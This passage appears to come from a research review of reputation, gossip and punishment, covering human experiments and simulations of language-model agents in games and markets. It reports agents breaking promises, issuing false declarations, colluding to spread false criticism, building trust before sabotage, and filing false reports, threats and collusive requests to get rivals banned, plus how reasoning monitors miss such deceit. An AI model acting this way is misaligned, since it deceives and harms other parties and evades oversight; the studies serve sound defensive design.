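People may be more willing to punish if they think that others disapprove too. In *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017), 102 students read short descriptions of bad behaviour. Sometimes they were also told that most earlier participants had judged the behaviour "extremely bad", and sometimes that most had thought it not terribly bad. The students were more outraged, and somewhat more willing to impose a fine, when told that most others had judged the behaviour extremely bad. The effect was small, and the fines were hypothetical and cost the students nothing to impose. Such an effect could help honest traders act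 together against a liar, but it would also help colluding raters, who could invent a consensus against an innocent seller.

### Fining those who do not fine

Each outsider would rather leave punishment to the others, which is the second-order free riding in the models. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) tested whether outsiders behave differently if they can punish each other. The offence in their experiment was failing to cooperate, so the results are only indirect evidence about lying.

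Two players had 40 points each, and each could send 16 to the other, who received three times as much. Outsiders with 60 points each then decided whether to fine the players. They could spend up to 10 points on each player, and every point they spent took 3 from that player. Some groups had one outsider and some had three. In a third set of groups, the three outsiders could also fine each other on the same terms. The participants were 254 people in Newcastle, England, and 262 in Sonipat, northern India. Each group played once.

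In Newcastle, when a player defected on a cooperator, a lone outsider fined the defector 83 per cent of the time. When there were three outsiders, each fined defectors less often and spent less on doing so. When the three could also fine each other, each punished these defectors about as much as a lone outsider did. In Sonipat, lone outsiders fined them only 37 per cent of the time, and having other outsiders present did not reduce that further.

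The table shows the average earnings, after fines, of players whose partners cooperated. Without fines, these players would have earned 72 points by cooperating and 88 by defecting.

| Outsiders | Newcastle, cooperating | Newcastle, defecting | Sonipat, cooperating | Sonipat, defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| three | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| three who could fine each other | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

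Cooperating earned reliably more than defecting only in Newcastle, and only when outsiders could fine each other. Under the same rules in Sonipat, defecting earned more. With three outsiders who could not fine each other, the differences in earnings were small in both cities and could be due to chance.

Many outsiders also punished other outsiders for being too lenient. When two outsiders fined a defector who had exploited a cooperator by different amounts, the one who had fined more then fined the other in 55 per cent of cases in Newcastle and 61 per cent in Sonipat. Among people, one extra level of punishment may therefore be enough, even though in theory it only moves the free-rider problem up a level.

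Yet these fines did not clearly lead to more cooperation. In Newcastle, 67 per cent of players cooperated when there was one outsider, 81 per cent when there were three, and 63 per cent when there were three who could fine each other. These differences could be due to chance. Players chose before they saw any fines and had no later rounds in which to learn.

Even with the strongest enforcement in Newcastle, a player whose partner defected earned more on average by defecting too (26.4 points) than by cooperating (17.1). Based on these figures, a player who cares only about points should cooperate if the partner is more than about 59 per cent likely to do so. The share of players who actually cooperated was just above that.

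### Paying outsiders to punish

*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) found that paying outsiders for each penalty they impose can backfire. A market operator might try such payments to solve the free-rider problem. In the experiment, one player received $20 and could either keep it all or split it equally with a second player. An outsider could then take $5 or $10 from the first player.

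In one experiment with 668 people, outsiders sometimes received a five-cent bonus for each penalty. With the bonus, they punished 72 per cent of the players who kept everything, up from 51 per cent without it. But they also punished 23 per cent of the players who had shared, up from 8 per cent. Players shared less when outsiders were paid to punish.

The players' financial incentives do not explain this drop. If every penalty was $10, keeping the money earned a player $5.70 more than sharing when outsiders were unpaid and $5.10 more when they were paid, so the incentive to keep it was slightly weaker with paid outsiders. Sharing also fell in the first round with paid outsiders, before anyone had experienced their penalties. Alam and Rai argue that people normally learn from a penalty what others think is right, and that they learn less from it when the punisher is paid, because the punisher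 may only want the money.

In another experiment, the computer penalised everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Players learned to share more, but after eight rounds they still shared less if they believed the outsider was paid. Payment did much less harm when the rules openly allowed outsiders to penalise only those who had kept everything. A data market could similarly pay for test results that prove a file is dirty, but not for unsupported accusations.

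Many people did not foresee the problem. When Alam and Rai asked 399 people in the second player's position to choose the arrangement that would earn them the most, 42.5 per cent chose a paid outsider, 24.5 per cent an unpaid one and 33 per cent none.

Unlike the players, an AI agent that responded only to expected income would not be suspicious of paid punishers. But it would still keep the money in every version of this game where outsiders punished at these rates, because the penalties were too small and too poorly targeted to make sharing more profitable.

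### Punishing the innocent and the cooperative

Some of these outsiders punished people they knew had cooperated, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Unlike a false accusation, it involves no mistake or deception about what happened. In Kamei and colleagues' study, outsiders set a separate fine for each possible outcome, so they always knew whether they were fining a cooperator.

When outsiders could fine each other, they still fined 28 per cent of players who had cooperated with another cooperator in Newcastle, and 23 per cent in Sonipat. Lone outsiders in Sonipat never fined such players, but with three outsiders, each did so about 15 per cent of the time even when they could not fine each other. Adding enforcers can therefore increase the risk that innocent people are punished.

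Such fines weaken deterrence in the same way as wrongful flags do. Under the strongest enforcement, outsiders in Newcastle fined 74 per cent of those who had defected on a cooperator and 28 per cent of mutual cooperators, a difference of 46 percentage points. In Sonipat, the difference was only about 25 points.

People may attract punishment by being unusually generous. *Justine Effect*, a Czech experiment, found that people who contributed far more than others were punished significantly more often than those who contributed slightly more than the median. The punishers had typically contributed less themselves. The researchers think the most likely reason is envy of someone unlike oneself, but they could not rule out other explanations. Similarly, a data seller that discloses every fault in its files might annoy rivals by making their silence look bad.

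Kamei and colleagues cite Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) as evidence that antisocial punishment (punishing people who cooperate) is widespread and undermines cooperation, and that people's willingness to cooperate and punish differs markedly between countries. Their results suggest that societies may also differ in how they restrain antisocial punishment. When one outsider fined a cooperator more than another outsider did, the one who had fined less then fined the other in 45 to 48 per cent of cases in Newcastle, but in 26 to 30 per cent in Sonipat. This may help explain why letting outsiders fine each other made defection unprofitable in one city but not the other.

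Kamei and colleagues chose India and Britain because family ties have historically been tighter in India, and earlier work linked looser ties to a greater willingness to punish on behalf of strangers. But students at two universities differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that the specific causes remain unclear.

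## Simulations of language-model agents that track reputation

Language models can play the same kinds of games as the people in these experiments. The models below are all older than the strongest ones now available, which may behave differently.

### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models behave when breaking a promise has no later consequences. Each model is given the rules of a one-round game and the moves that it and the other players have publicly announced. It then chooses its actual move in private, with instructions to maximise its payout.

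The models broke an average of 56.6 per cent of their promises across six games. Gemini 3 Flash broke 68 per cent, GPT-5 64 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 57 per cent. Qwen3-30B, a small model, broke only 29 per cent. The average rate was almost the same with three, four or five players.

Shi and colleagues then sorted the broken promises by who gained, assuming that everyone else kept their word. The table shows how often models broke a promise in each way when the game gave them the chance.

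| Effect on the promise-breaker | Effect on the group | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| gains | no harm | leaving a chore to someone else who has promised to do it | 72.9% |
| gains | loses | keeping tokens promised to a shared fund | 38.4% |
| no gain | gains | catching fewer fish than announced, to save a shared lake | 27.7% |
| no gain | no gain | catching so many fish that the lake collapses | 19.3% |

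The first kind is more harmful than it looks. In the chore game, a player who volunteers gets 0, a player who leaves the chore to another volunteer gets 1, and everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. Suppose three players have all promised to volunteer. A player can gain 1 by backing out, as long as another keeps its promise. But if the other two each independently back out 73 per cent of the time, a player who also backs out loses about 2.2 on average. Copies of the same model could do even worse, because they would tend to make the same choice.

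The second kind occurred mostly in two games, the shared fund and a restaurant bill that diners split equally. In both, any broken promise that benefits the player who breaks it hurts the group. With three players, the fund multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the total equally, so a player who promises five tokens but keeps them gains 2.5, and each of the others loses 2.5.

Shi and colleagues call every broken promise a lie, but they assigned the promises to the models so that every model would face the same choices. They expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but a model that writes its own announcement may choose one it has reason to keep.

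Most models also rarely mentioned that they were breaking a promise. GPT-5.1 rated the stated reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, and for most models, more than half of it showed little or no awareness of the promise. The models were told to give only a brief reason, so some may have noticed the promise without mentioning it. Even so, a monitor that searched agents' stated reasoning for mentions of deceit would miss many of these cases.

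### False declarations of attack

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents wrote their own declarations. Twenty copies of GPT-5 mini each ran a small economy with industry and an army. The game lasted up to 40 turns. Each turn, an agent could build more of either and attack one neighbour to seize some of its industry. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. The prompt included a false claim that agents could restore the biosphere.

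Agents could also tell their neighbours whom they would attack next turn, or that they would attack nobody. They acted against 44 per cent of these declarations when they had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when the prompt said they were allowed to.

Most false declarations were bluffs, where the agent announced an attack and made none, or diversions, where it attacked someone else. Agents rarely promised peace and then attacked (about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations). Allowing agents to lie doubled diversions from 17 to 34 per cent, which accounts for most of the overall increase. Some false declarations were probably changes of plan rather than lies, because agents declared their plans a turn ahead and could then see that a target had strengthened its army.

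In some runs, agents also saw how truthful each neighbour had been. The simulation compiled this record, so agents could not falsify it. With the record, the share of runs ending in extinction fell from 13 per cent to zero, and agents without permission to lie preserved 54 per cent of the biosphere instead of 40. Broken promises of peace became rarer, but the overall rate of false declarations hardly changed, so the improved survival is not evidence that agents became more honest overall.

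This is likely because an agent lost little by being known as a bluffer, since it could still build and attack. The value of being believed, *v*, was small in the deterrence condition.

Bhandary and colleagues also tested disclosure by telling agents each turn how much of the biosphere was left. Agents were allowed to lie in these runs, and 65 to 70 per cent of their declarations were false with or without disclosure. But disclosure led to fewer diversions and more bluffs, much as the fine in Cologne led advisers to evade instead of lie.

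Disclosure did not protect the biosphere either. When the biosphere started large, informed agents preserved 57 per cent of it and uninformed agents preserved 73 per cent, perhaps because the informed agents could see that plenty was left. The paper's abstract says that this information reduces depletion, but these figures show the opposite. When the biosphere started small, every run ended in extinction, although informed agents attacked each other less. Each comparison had only five runs per condition.

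### ALIGN: a public log of judgements

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can build reputations entirely from each other's messages. Their system, ALIGN, prompts the recipient of an action to describe it to all the other agents.

The main test is a donation game with nine agents and 36 rounds. In each round, one agent can give up 1 so that another receives 5. The donor first reads a public log of earlier messages and its own record of past rounds, and decides whether to help. Only the recipient sees the decision. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words about the donor for the log. Both agents also write a short reflection for their own memory. No two agents meet twice, so only others who have read the log can reward or punish a donor.

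In one version, the researchers tell the agents in the prompt that the game lasts exactly 36 rounds. Purely selfish agents would then never help, because helping in the last round brings no later reward, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first. In the other version, the researchers tell the agents that rounds continue indefinitely, but still stop after 36. Helping can then benefit a selfish agent if *w* is at least *c*/*b* (0.2 here), and the prompt sets *w* at 0.99.

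The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, while chat models answer more directly.

| Model | Type | Indefinite game, no gossip | Indefinite game, gossip | 36 rounds announced, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
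| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip made every model cooperate more in the indefinite game. When they knew which round was the last, the reasoning models almost never helped, whereas GPT-4o mini helped nearly every time, even though helping was against its own interest. But each agent acted as donor only four times per run, and results for some models varied widely, with standard errors of 22 percentage points for Gemini and 24 for Qwen.

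Gossip did not work for every model. In an investment game, agents running DeepSeek with reasoning invested nothing without gossip and 70 per cent of their money with it, while Kimi-K2 agents invested nothing either way.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller that delivers low quality to a trusting buyer earns 3 instead of 2, and the buyer gets 0 instead of 3. Agents generally earned more when buyers could post reviews, but these buyers learn the quality right after the sale, unlike the buyer of the data file.

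### Did it matter whether the gossip was true?

Zhu and colleagues prove that helping and honest gossip can form an equilibrium. However, honest gossip survives in the proof only because witnesses gain nothing by lying. They also lose nothing by lying, as in Számadó and colleagues' model, where honesty drifted at random. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody helps and everyone ignores the gossip.

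Some agents posted false messages. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help. A Qwen agent accused a donor of defecting, although the donor had helped it, and urged others not to help that donor. Neither agent had an obvious reason to lie, so these may have been mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured the tone of messages, which is only a rough guide to their truth, since a neutral message about a refusal can be accurate.

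Cooperation may have survived these falsehoods because agents had much more to lose than to gain by refusing to help. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, an agent that keeps its good reputation can expect to earn about 198 over an unending game, while refusing to help saves only 1. If a report led others to refuse the offender permanently, refusing would lose an agent about 4 in future earnings on average, even if recipients reported only one refusal in fifty. A data seller could gain much more by skipping an expensive cleaning job.

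In one extension, donors could also report their own conduct and lie about it. The strong reasoning models remained cooperative and honest. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, and they ended up with lower long-term earnings. Because donors reported only on themselves, this test does not show whether agents would tell the truth about a rival.

Cooperation also depended on how the messages were worded. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they specified in the prompt which number meant good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than with full messages. The tags in Odouard and Price's model have the same ambiguity. Ordinary language avoids this problem because the models can already interpret praise and criticism.

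### How ALIGN coped with hostile agents

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never helped and never gossiped. The other agents criticised it, and helped it less the more times it refused to help. Reasoning models criticised it more harshly than chat models did.

The researchers then added two colluders that praised each other, falsely criticised everyone else and never helped. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the colluders. Capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false criticism.

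These colluders were fairly easy to expose, because each refusal gave another agent a reason to complain about them. A colluder that always helped, and lied only about its rivals, would attract no such complaints. An owner with enough Sybil identities could also fill the log with praise for its own agents.

### RepuNet: private records and a choice of partners

RepuNet has no public log. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), who present it in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, have each agent keep its own file on the agents it knows. (MASs are multi-agent systems.)

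After two agents meet, each writes an assessment of the other and of itself, with a score from −1 to 1. Each then decides whether to keep the other as a partner. An agent that is especially pleased or displeased with the other can gossip to a third agent of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, based on the gossiper's reputation and the amount of past gossip the listener found unbelievable. It then updates its score for the agent the gossip was about and can drop that agent as a partner. Gossip alone cannot create a link between agents that have never met.

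Ren and colleagues ran 20 agents, mostly on GPT-4o mini, in three settings. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which the prompts described half the agents as self-interested and half as altruistic. In the second, agents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving scheme. The third was an investment game in which one agent proposed how to share the proceeds and another invested. The proposer then received double the amount invested and could either keep to the proposal or break it.

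The table compares the full system with versions that lacked gossip, reputations or both. The figures are averages over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Almost all the benefit came from agents' own records. Adding gossip raised cooperation by 2 to 4 percentage points compared with using those records alone, which is about as much as results varied between runs. With only 20 agents, each one soon learned about many of the others directly. Gossip might matter more in a large market where most buyers and sellers are strangers.

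Reputations also changed the behaviour of agents with selfish instructions. If all agents played equally often, the 93 per cent cooperation rate with RepuNet means that the self-interested half cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. Without RepuNet, the rate was 9 per cent, even though half the agents were supposed to be altruistic. Results were similar with Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both cooperated 95 per cent of the time with RepuNet, but only 10 and 25 per cent respectively without it.

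In RepuNet, agents with low reputation scores ended up with few partners, while those with high scores formed dense clusters. The agents ostracized others through many separate decisions, without an operator ordering a ban. Ren and colleagues illustrate this pattern with snapshots from one run in each setting. But every agent followed the same reputation procedure, so the results do not show how well RepuNet would handle a new agent designed to spread false gossip or to return under a new name.

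Listeners judged whether gossip was believable rather than checking whether it was true. As in Samu and Takács's experiment with people, a smear could do more damage if it came from an agent with a good reputation. About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy setting was positive. The agents may not have been exaggerating, since 85 per cent of them were taking part in the scheme by the end and deserved the praise.

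RepuNet's closest test of honesty is its investment game, because the agent that handles the money also proposes how to split it. Without RepuNet, these agents often took more than they had proposed, and the network of partners eventually fell apart. With it, they almost always kept to the agreed split.

### When a contract can replace a reputation

*CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark that compares reputation with other ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents. It uses a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price receives a bonus. One of the alternatives to reputation is a contract, in which players agree in advance to transfer money depending on what each player does.

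In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a contract requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 3, defecting on a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if they never meet again and nobody else learns what they did.

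This kind of contract would suit agents with short projects or disposable names, because it does not depend on future income. But someone has to verify what each player did and enforce the payment. In the data sale, that would be practical for duplicate records but much harder for wrong labels.

### Earning trust in order to betray it

All the agents described so far could gain from a reputation for cooperating. In the hidden-role game Avalon, good players try to complete a series of missions, while evil players win by hiding their role and sabotaging enough missions. An evil player can help the first missions succeed to appear good, then sabotage a later one.

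In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five language-model agents played 188 games. Roles changed at random between games, but the agents kept their names and memories. After each game, they wrote notes on their own play and on the other players, which they later used to decide whom to trust.

When the models used more reasoning effort, evil players in Avalon passed early missions to build trust in 75 per cent of games, compared with 36 per cent at low effort. Sobel's opportunistic adviser also builds trust this way, by behaving well early on. So a buyer can't assume that a seller's agent has a more reliable record because it is more capable. But passing early missions is also ordinary good play in Avalon, and the models may have learned it from human players' advice.

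A record of lies is also less useful for predicting future lies in Avalon than in a market. The rules require evil players to deceive, and a player that was evil in the last game may well be good in the next. A seller's agent usually has the same interest in every sale, so its past claims should be a better guide to its next claim.

### Learning agents that have read no theory

Two studies used agents that learn by trial and error or by calculating how to raise their income. These agents are not language models, so they cannot have learned the theory of reputation from books or articles.

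In Wu's simulation of the prisoner's dilemma, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, while agents without them learned to defect. Sharing opinions more widely made little difference, probably because each agent met four others in every round and soon knew most of the population first-hand. This may also explain why gossip added little to RepuNet.

But the training reward for Wu's agents included their own reputation score, from −1 to 1, on top of their earnings in the game, so they did not have to discover that a good reputation benefits them. Defecting raised an agent's earnings by 1 and could lower its score by as much as 2, so the score alone could make cooperation worthwhile.

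In the apple-harvesting game, agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for agents without them. The harvest was largest when agents shared opinions with everyone, but it was divided less equally. Wu suggests that the whole population targeted agents with bad reputations, repeatedly using a beam to remove them from play for a while, which left them little chance to restore their reputations.

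In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied a learning agent that chooses its gossip only to raise its own income. In the main test, the agent plays with one partner that becomes more generous as its own reputation and the agent's improve, and another that never helps. The agent builds a model of how both partners respond to reputations, then calculates how a small change in one of its acts or messages would affect later reputations and, through them, its earnings.

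This agent learned both whom to help and what to say about others, and earned 99 per cent of what it would have earned under full cooperation. Agents trained with standard learning methods learned to almost never help. The messages helped the learner because a good report made the generous partner give more. Lin and colleagues measured whether the gossip increased earnings, but not whether it was true.

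When the researchers removed repeated meetings, the agent's earnings fell to 79 per cent and it began to send the same message about everyone. It had little to gain from influencing someone it would not deal with again, so its gossip stopped carrying information. A buyer's agent that reviews a seller it will never use again is in much the same position, and may need a fee, a penalty or a trained habit of honesty to make its review informative.

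### What each study measured

The table compares the eight studies. The last column shows whether the agents could have been repeating familiar theory or advice.

| Study | Truth of messages or cooperation? | Did agents have a motive to gossip falsely? | Could agents be repeating what they had read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | whether agents kept assigned promises | no gossip, but breaking a promise often paid | yes, these are well-known games |
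| Bhandary and colleagues | both, though changes of plan count as false | no gossip, but agents could gain by hiding their own plans | less likely, as the game is unusual |
| Zhu and colleagues (ALIGN) | mainly cooperation, with one test of honest self-reports | not regular agents; the researchers made the colluders lie | yes, and some prompts included game theory |
| Ren and colleagues (RepuNet) | mainly cooperation, plus promised splits in one game | no direct reward for it | yes, especially in the prisoner's dilemma |
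| *CoopEval* | cooperation | payoffs depend on moves, not on gossip | yes, all four games are well known |
| Ellawela | trust-building before sabotage | yes, evil players win by misleading others | yes, players publish advice on Avalon |
| Wu | cooperation | no, agents always share their real opinions | no |
| Lin and colleagues | the learner's earnings | yes, whenever false gossip raised its earnings | no |

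The results for ALIGN's reasoning models match the textbook prediction almost exactly. Both versions of the donation game lasted 36 rounds, so the models were responding only to what the prompt said about the ending. A model could do this by working out the consequences or by recognising a familiar problem. One agent justified its choice with the "one-shot deviation principle", a standard tool of game theory, but some of ALIGN's prompts mention that principle. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models helped more when the prompt put more weight on future rewards, which suggests that the models were not repeating a fixed answer.

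For a market operator, the source of the behaviour matters less than whether it carries over to new situations. An agent that has learned from textbooks that helping others benefits the helper in a long game may behave well in a donation game. It could still lie about a competitor in a data market, where a false report brings in customers and the standard examples offer little guidance.

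## Simulations in which agents report and remove each other

In most of the simulations above, gossip could at most drive away some of an agent's partners. On a platform that bans offenders, a single false report can remove a rival and leave its customers to the accuser. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how language-model agents use that power and which ways of handling reports protect innocent agents.

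### Three competitions

The agents compete for 15 rounds in one of three settings. In the marketing setting, 16 to 64 agents each write a post advertising an assigned product, and 64 simulated users each vote for the post they like best. In the chatbot setting, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake of 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish a round, the remaining fish breed, and the fishery closes permanently if fewer than 100 are left.

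Each setting has written rules, which Ye and Steinhardt adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. The rules forbid false product claims, misinformation and dishonest catch reports, but also hate speech, privacy violations and overfishing. The results therefore concern rule-breaking in general, not just lying.

An agent can report any number of others each round by naming each target and giving a reason. Reporting is free. Everyone sees the list of banned agents, but nobody learns who reported them or whether a report passed a check. A banned agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

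### How the researchers made and judged the bad agents

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad, and all ran on the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt made the main group of bad agents by training the model further on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples dealt with marketing, fishing or reporting, but earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The good agents got the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone cannot explain the differences between the groups.

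Ye and Steinhardt also used three prompts to create bad agents. One told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics. Another added a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told the agent to invent reasons for reporting competitors. The good agents in these runs had a prompt asking them to follow the rules and report any violations they saw.

GPT-5 mini judged who had broken the rules by reading each agent's last three rounds, including its written reasoning. A report counted as false if GPT-5 mini had not flagged its target. Ye and Steinhardt compared these verdicts with those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, and GPT-5 mini mostly erred by missing offenders. Among the agents that GPT-5 mini cleared, the stronger judge found that 13 per cent of the marketing agents, 28 per cent of the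 chatbots and 37 per cent of the fishers had broken a rule. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably true. These errors should affect good and bad reporters alike, so they are unlikely to explain the gap between them.

### False reports that nobody asked for

Ye and Steinhardt began with a naive rule under which any report removes its target at once. In the marketing and chatbot settings, reports from the specially trained bad agents were false much more often than reports from good agents. As a result, good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. The researchers got the same result with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

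Some bad marketing agents wrote down their motives. One decided to report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Such passages are better evidence of a selfish motive than of a lie, because the agent does not say whether it believes the accusation. A data seller could report a rival for selfish reasons and still be right about the duplicates.

In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt's explanation is that a marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher benefits most from removing whoever catches the most. With their settings, the lake can replace at most 225 fish a round. Twenty agents that share this equally catch about 11 each, but a single agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses up nearly half of it. Removing that agent leaves far more fish for the others than removing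 a restrained one, so even a selfish agent does best by reporting the one that overfishes.

Agents that were only prompted to win at all costs also filed many false reports in the fishery, and under the naive rule most of the agents were gone within three rounds. In the other two settings, this prompt raised the number of false reports only modestly, and it approached the level of the specially trained agents only when the prompt also hinted at misusing reports.

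The chatbot prompts may have encouraged some of the abuse. In early trials, agents seldom thought about reporting, and good agents missed obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt therefore added a reminder to think about how to climb the leaderboard and whether the last opponent had broken a rule. Agents could have inferred from this pairing that reporting was a way to climb. But good agents got the same reminder, and the marketing agents filed false reports without it.

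The bad agents filed false reports at roughly the same rate however many competitors they had, which suggests they did not calculate their gains closely. If votes divide evenly, removing one of 16 marketing agents gives each of the others about 0.27 extra votes a round, while removing one of 64 gives them only about 0.016. Bad agents trained on 20,000 harmful examples filed more false reports than those trained on 10,000.

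A few bad agents also used private messages to threaten competitors or ask other agents to report someone. A rule based on the number of accusers would be vulnerable to this kind of collusion.

### Five ways to handle a report

The simplest improvement on removing every reported agent is to check each report first. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the reason for the report and the target's visible actions from the last three rounds. It scores the accusation 0, 0.5 or 1, and the platform removes the target only if the score is 1. Ye and Steinhardt chose a small model because a platform may have to check many reports.

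False reporters lose nothing under this rule, so they can try again every round, and each attempt requires another check. Repeated attempts also increase an innocent agent's risk of removal. If the check wrongly upholds 5 per cent of false accusations, and its errors are independent, an innocent agent that faces 20 accusations has a 64 per cent chance of being removed.

The platform can discourage this by removing the reporter whenever the check rejects a report. But this rule also removes an honest reporter after a single mistake, whether the reporter or the small model made it. If agents knew about the rule, cautious ones would not report anything they could not easily prove.

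A less drastic rule keeps a reliability score for each reporter. Let *u* be the number of an agent's reports that the check has upheld and *r* the number it has rejected. The agent's reliability is

(2 + *u*) / (3 + *u* + *r*).

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3, as if it had already filed two good reports and one bad one. Each report adds the reporter's reliability to a suspicion score for the target. Once that score reaches 2/3, the platform checks the target, updates the records of the agents that reported it and resets the score. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with one report, while an agent with a poor record has to report repeatedly or wait for others to report the same target.

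An agent can exploit this rule by mixing true reports with false ones. If a third of its reports are false, its reliability stays at about 2/3 indefinitely. Counting each rejected report three times makes this harder:

(2 + *u*) / (3 + *u* + 3*r*).

Ye and Steinhardt analysed this fixed penalty only mathematically. The last rule they simulated uses an escalating penalty, in which the first rejected report counts 3, the next 6, the next 9 and so on:

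(2 + *u*) / (3 + *u* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *r*)).

The table compares the three formulas for an agent with four upheld and four rejected reports. The last column shows how many of an agent's 100 reports could be false without its reliability falling below 2/3, if the check never made a mistake.

| Penalty for a rejected report | Reliability after 4 upheld and 4 rejected | Reports it then needs to trigger a check alone | False reports possible in 100 |
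|---|---|---|---|
| same weight as an upheld one | 6/11, or 0.55 | 2 | 33 |
| three times the weight | 6/19, or 0.32 | 3 | 14 |
| escalating | 6/37, or 0.16 | 5 | 5 |

If such an agent continued to make false reports half the time, its reliability would settle near 0.5 with equal weights and near 0.25 with the fixed penalty, but would keep falling towards zero with the escalating penalty.

Honest agents that report often face the same decline. If the check wrongly rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the escalating penalty pushes the agent's reliability below 2/3 after about 30 reports. A single report from that agent then no longer triggers a check. This would matter little in a run of 15 rounds, but a permanent market would probably have to let old rejections expire.

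### How well the five rules worked

Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 combinations of three settings and four kinds of bad agent. Their score compares the share of bad agents removed with the share of good agents removed over the rounds. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 roughly means that a rule removes twice as many bad agents as random removal would for the same loss of good agents.

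The first three columns of results are for the specially trained bad agents, and the last two cover all 12 combinations.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove on report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
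| weight reports by reliability | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| weight them with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The rule with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters came first in five of the six combinations where the prompts encouraged abuse, because the bad agents filed so many false reports that they were easy to identify. But it also gave the worst single result, 0.72 with the specially trained chatbots. When bad agents are less blatant, this rule mainly removes good agents whose reports the check rejects. An operator that does not know what kind of bad agent to expect would therefore do better with escalating penalties.

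Small differences in these scores mean little. When Ye and Steinhardt varied the penalty factor, using fewer runs, chatbots told to win at all costs scored 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 for factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The researchers attribute such jumps to chance.

The score also does not show how many bad agents remain at the end, and escalating penalties removed them rather slowly in some settings. It may understate how well the rule that removes false reporters works. An agent counts as bad only if it has broken one of the setting's rules, and the marketing rules concern advertisements, so removing an agent that advertised honestly but lied about its rivals could count as a mistake.

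Weighting reports can reduce the text processing needed for checks, because reports from unreliable agents trigger fewer of them. With the specially trained bad agents, the escalating rule processed 24 per cent less text than checking every report did in the marketing setting, and 37 per cent less in the chatbot setting. But it processed more text in four of the 12 combinations, including 71 per cent more in one of them. One likely reason is that it left more agents in the game to report each other.

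These results show how well each rule filters out false reports, but not whether it deters them. Agents were told that a report could get its target banned, but were told of no penalty for false reports, and they never learned whether their own reports had passed. Under the two weighted rules, a false reporter loses influence but keeps its income, whereas Odouard and Price's false reporters lose future help. For example, a data seller could falsely report its rivals until its reports no longer counted, without losing any sales.

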